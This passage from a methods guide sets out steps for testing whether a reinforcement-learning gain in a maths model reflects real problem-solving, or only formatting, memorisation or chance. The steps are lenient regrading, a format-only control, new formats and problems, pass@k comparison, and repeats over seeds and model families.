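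2. **Regrade both models with a lenient checker.** Save the full responses and apply one set of rules that accepts an answer wherever the model states it. Use a model judge for responses with no extracted answer, and read about 100 cases in which the strict and lenient checkers disagree. If the gain disappears, it came from format. If it remains, the trained model gives more correct answers, but they could still come from a better method or from memory. Count responses that reached the length limit separately, since learning to finish is a real improvement but a different one from learning to solve harder problems.

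3. **Train a format-only control.** Start from the same model, with the same problems, prompt and number of steps, and give 1 to every well-formed response and 0 to the rest. Compare it with the main run at several checkpoints, using the lenient checker. Suppose the starting model scores 60%, the control 63% and the main run 70%. Rewarding correct answers then added 7 points beyond the control. If the two runs score the same, there is no evidence that the correctness reward helped. The control can also collapse. In the small GSM8K experiment, a format-only reward raised the share of well-formed answers to 100% but reduced last-number accuracy from 22.8% to 2.5%. A control like that shows that format alone is a harmful reward, but it can't estimate how much of the main run's gain came from format.

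4. **Change the format and the problems, one at a time.** First ask both models for the answer in a form that neither the training prompt nor the reward used, such as a last line beginning with "Answer". If the gain appears only in the trained format, the model has mainly learned that format. If the trained model still solves the problems but ignores the new instruction, training has made it less flexible. Then return to the original format and use problems written after the model's training data ends. A gain that appears only on old problems suggests memorisation, especially if the model can complete their text from the first 60%. Replacing the numbers in old problems is a weaker test. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate after such changes but stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories.

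5. **Compare pass@k.** Sample at least 64 responses per problem from each model and compare pass@1, pass@16 and pass@64 with the lenient checker. A higher score at every k suggests that the model can solve problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved. If only pass@1 rises, the model has become more reliable on problems that it could already solve sometimes. Lyu cites work by Yue and others in which trained models did better at small k and their base models did better at large k. With a strict checker, better formatting can produce part of this pattern. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and puts it in a box 55% of the time, its pass@1 is 33%, but its pass@16 is already 99.8%. Better formatting can then raise pass@1 a great deal and pass@16 hardly at all.

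6. **Repeat the training over seeds and on another model family.** Use at least three seeds for both the main run and the control, and report every run. If the difference between them is no larger than the spread among runs with the same reward, it could be chance. On 500 problems, a score near 50% also has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone. A result that holds across seeds but only for Qwen models may depend on what those models learned in pretraining. If it also holds for a model such as OLMo2, which improved little with uninformative rewards, there is better reason to attribute it to the reward.
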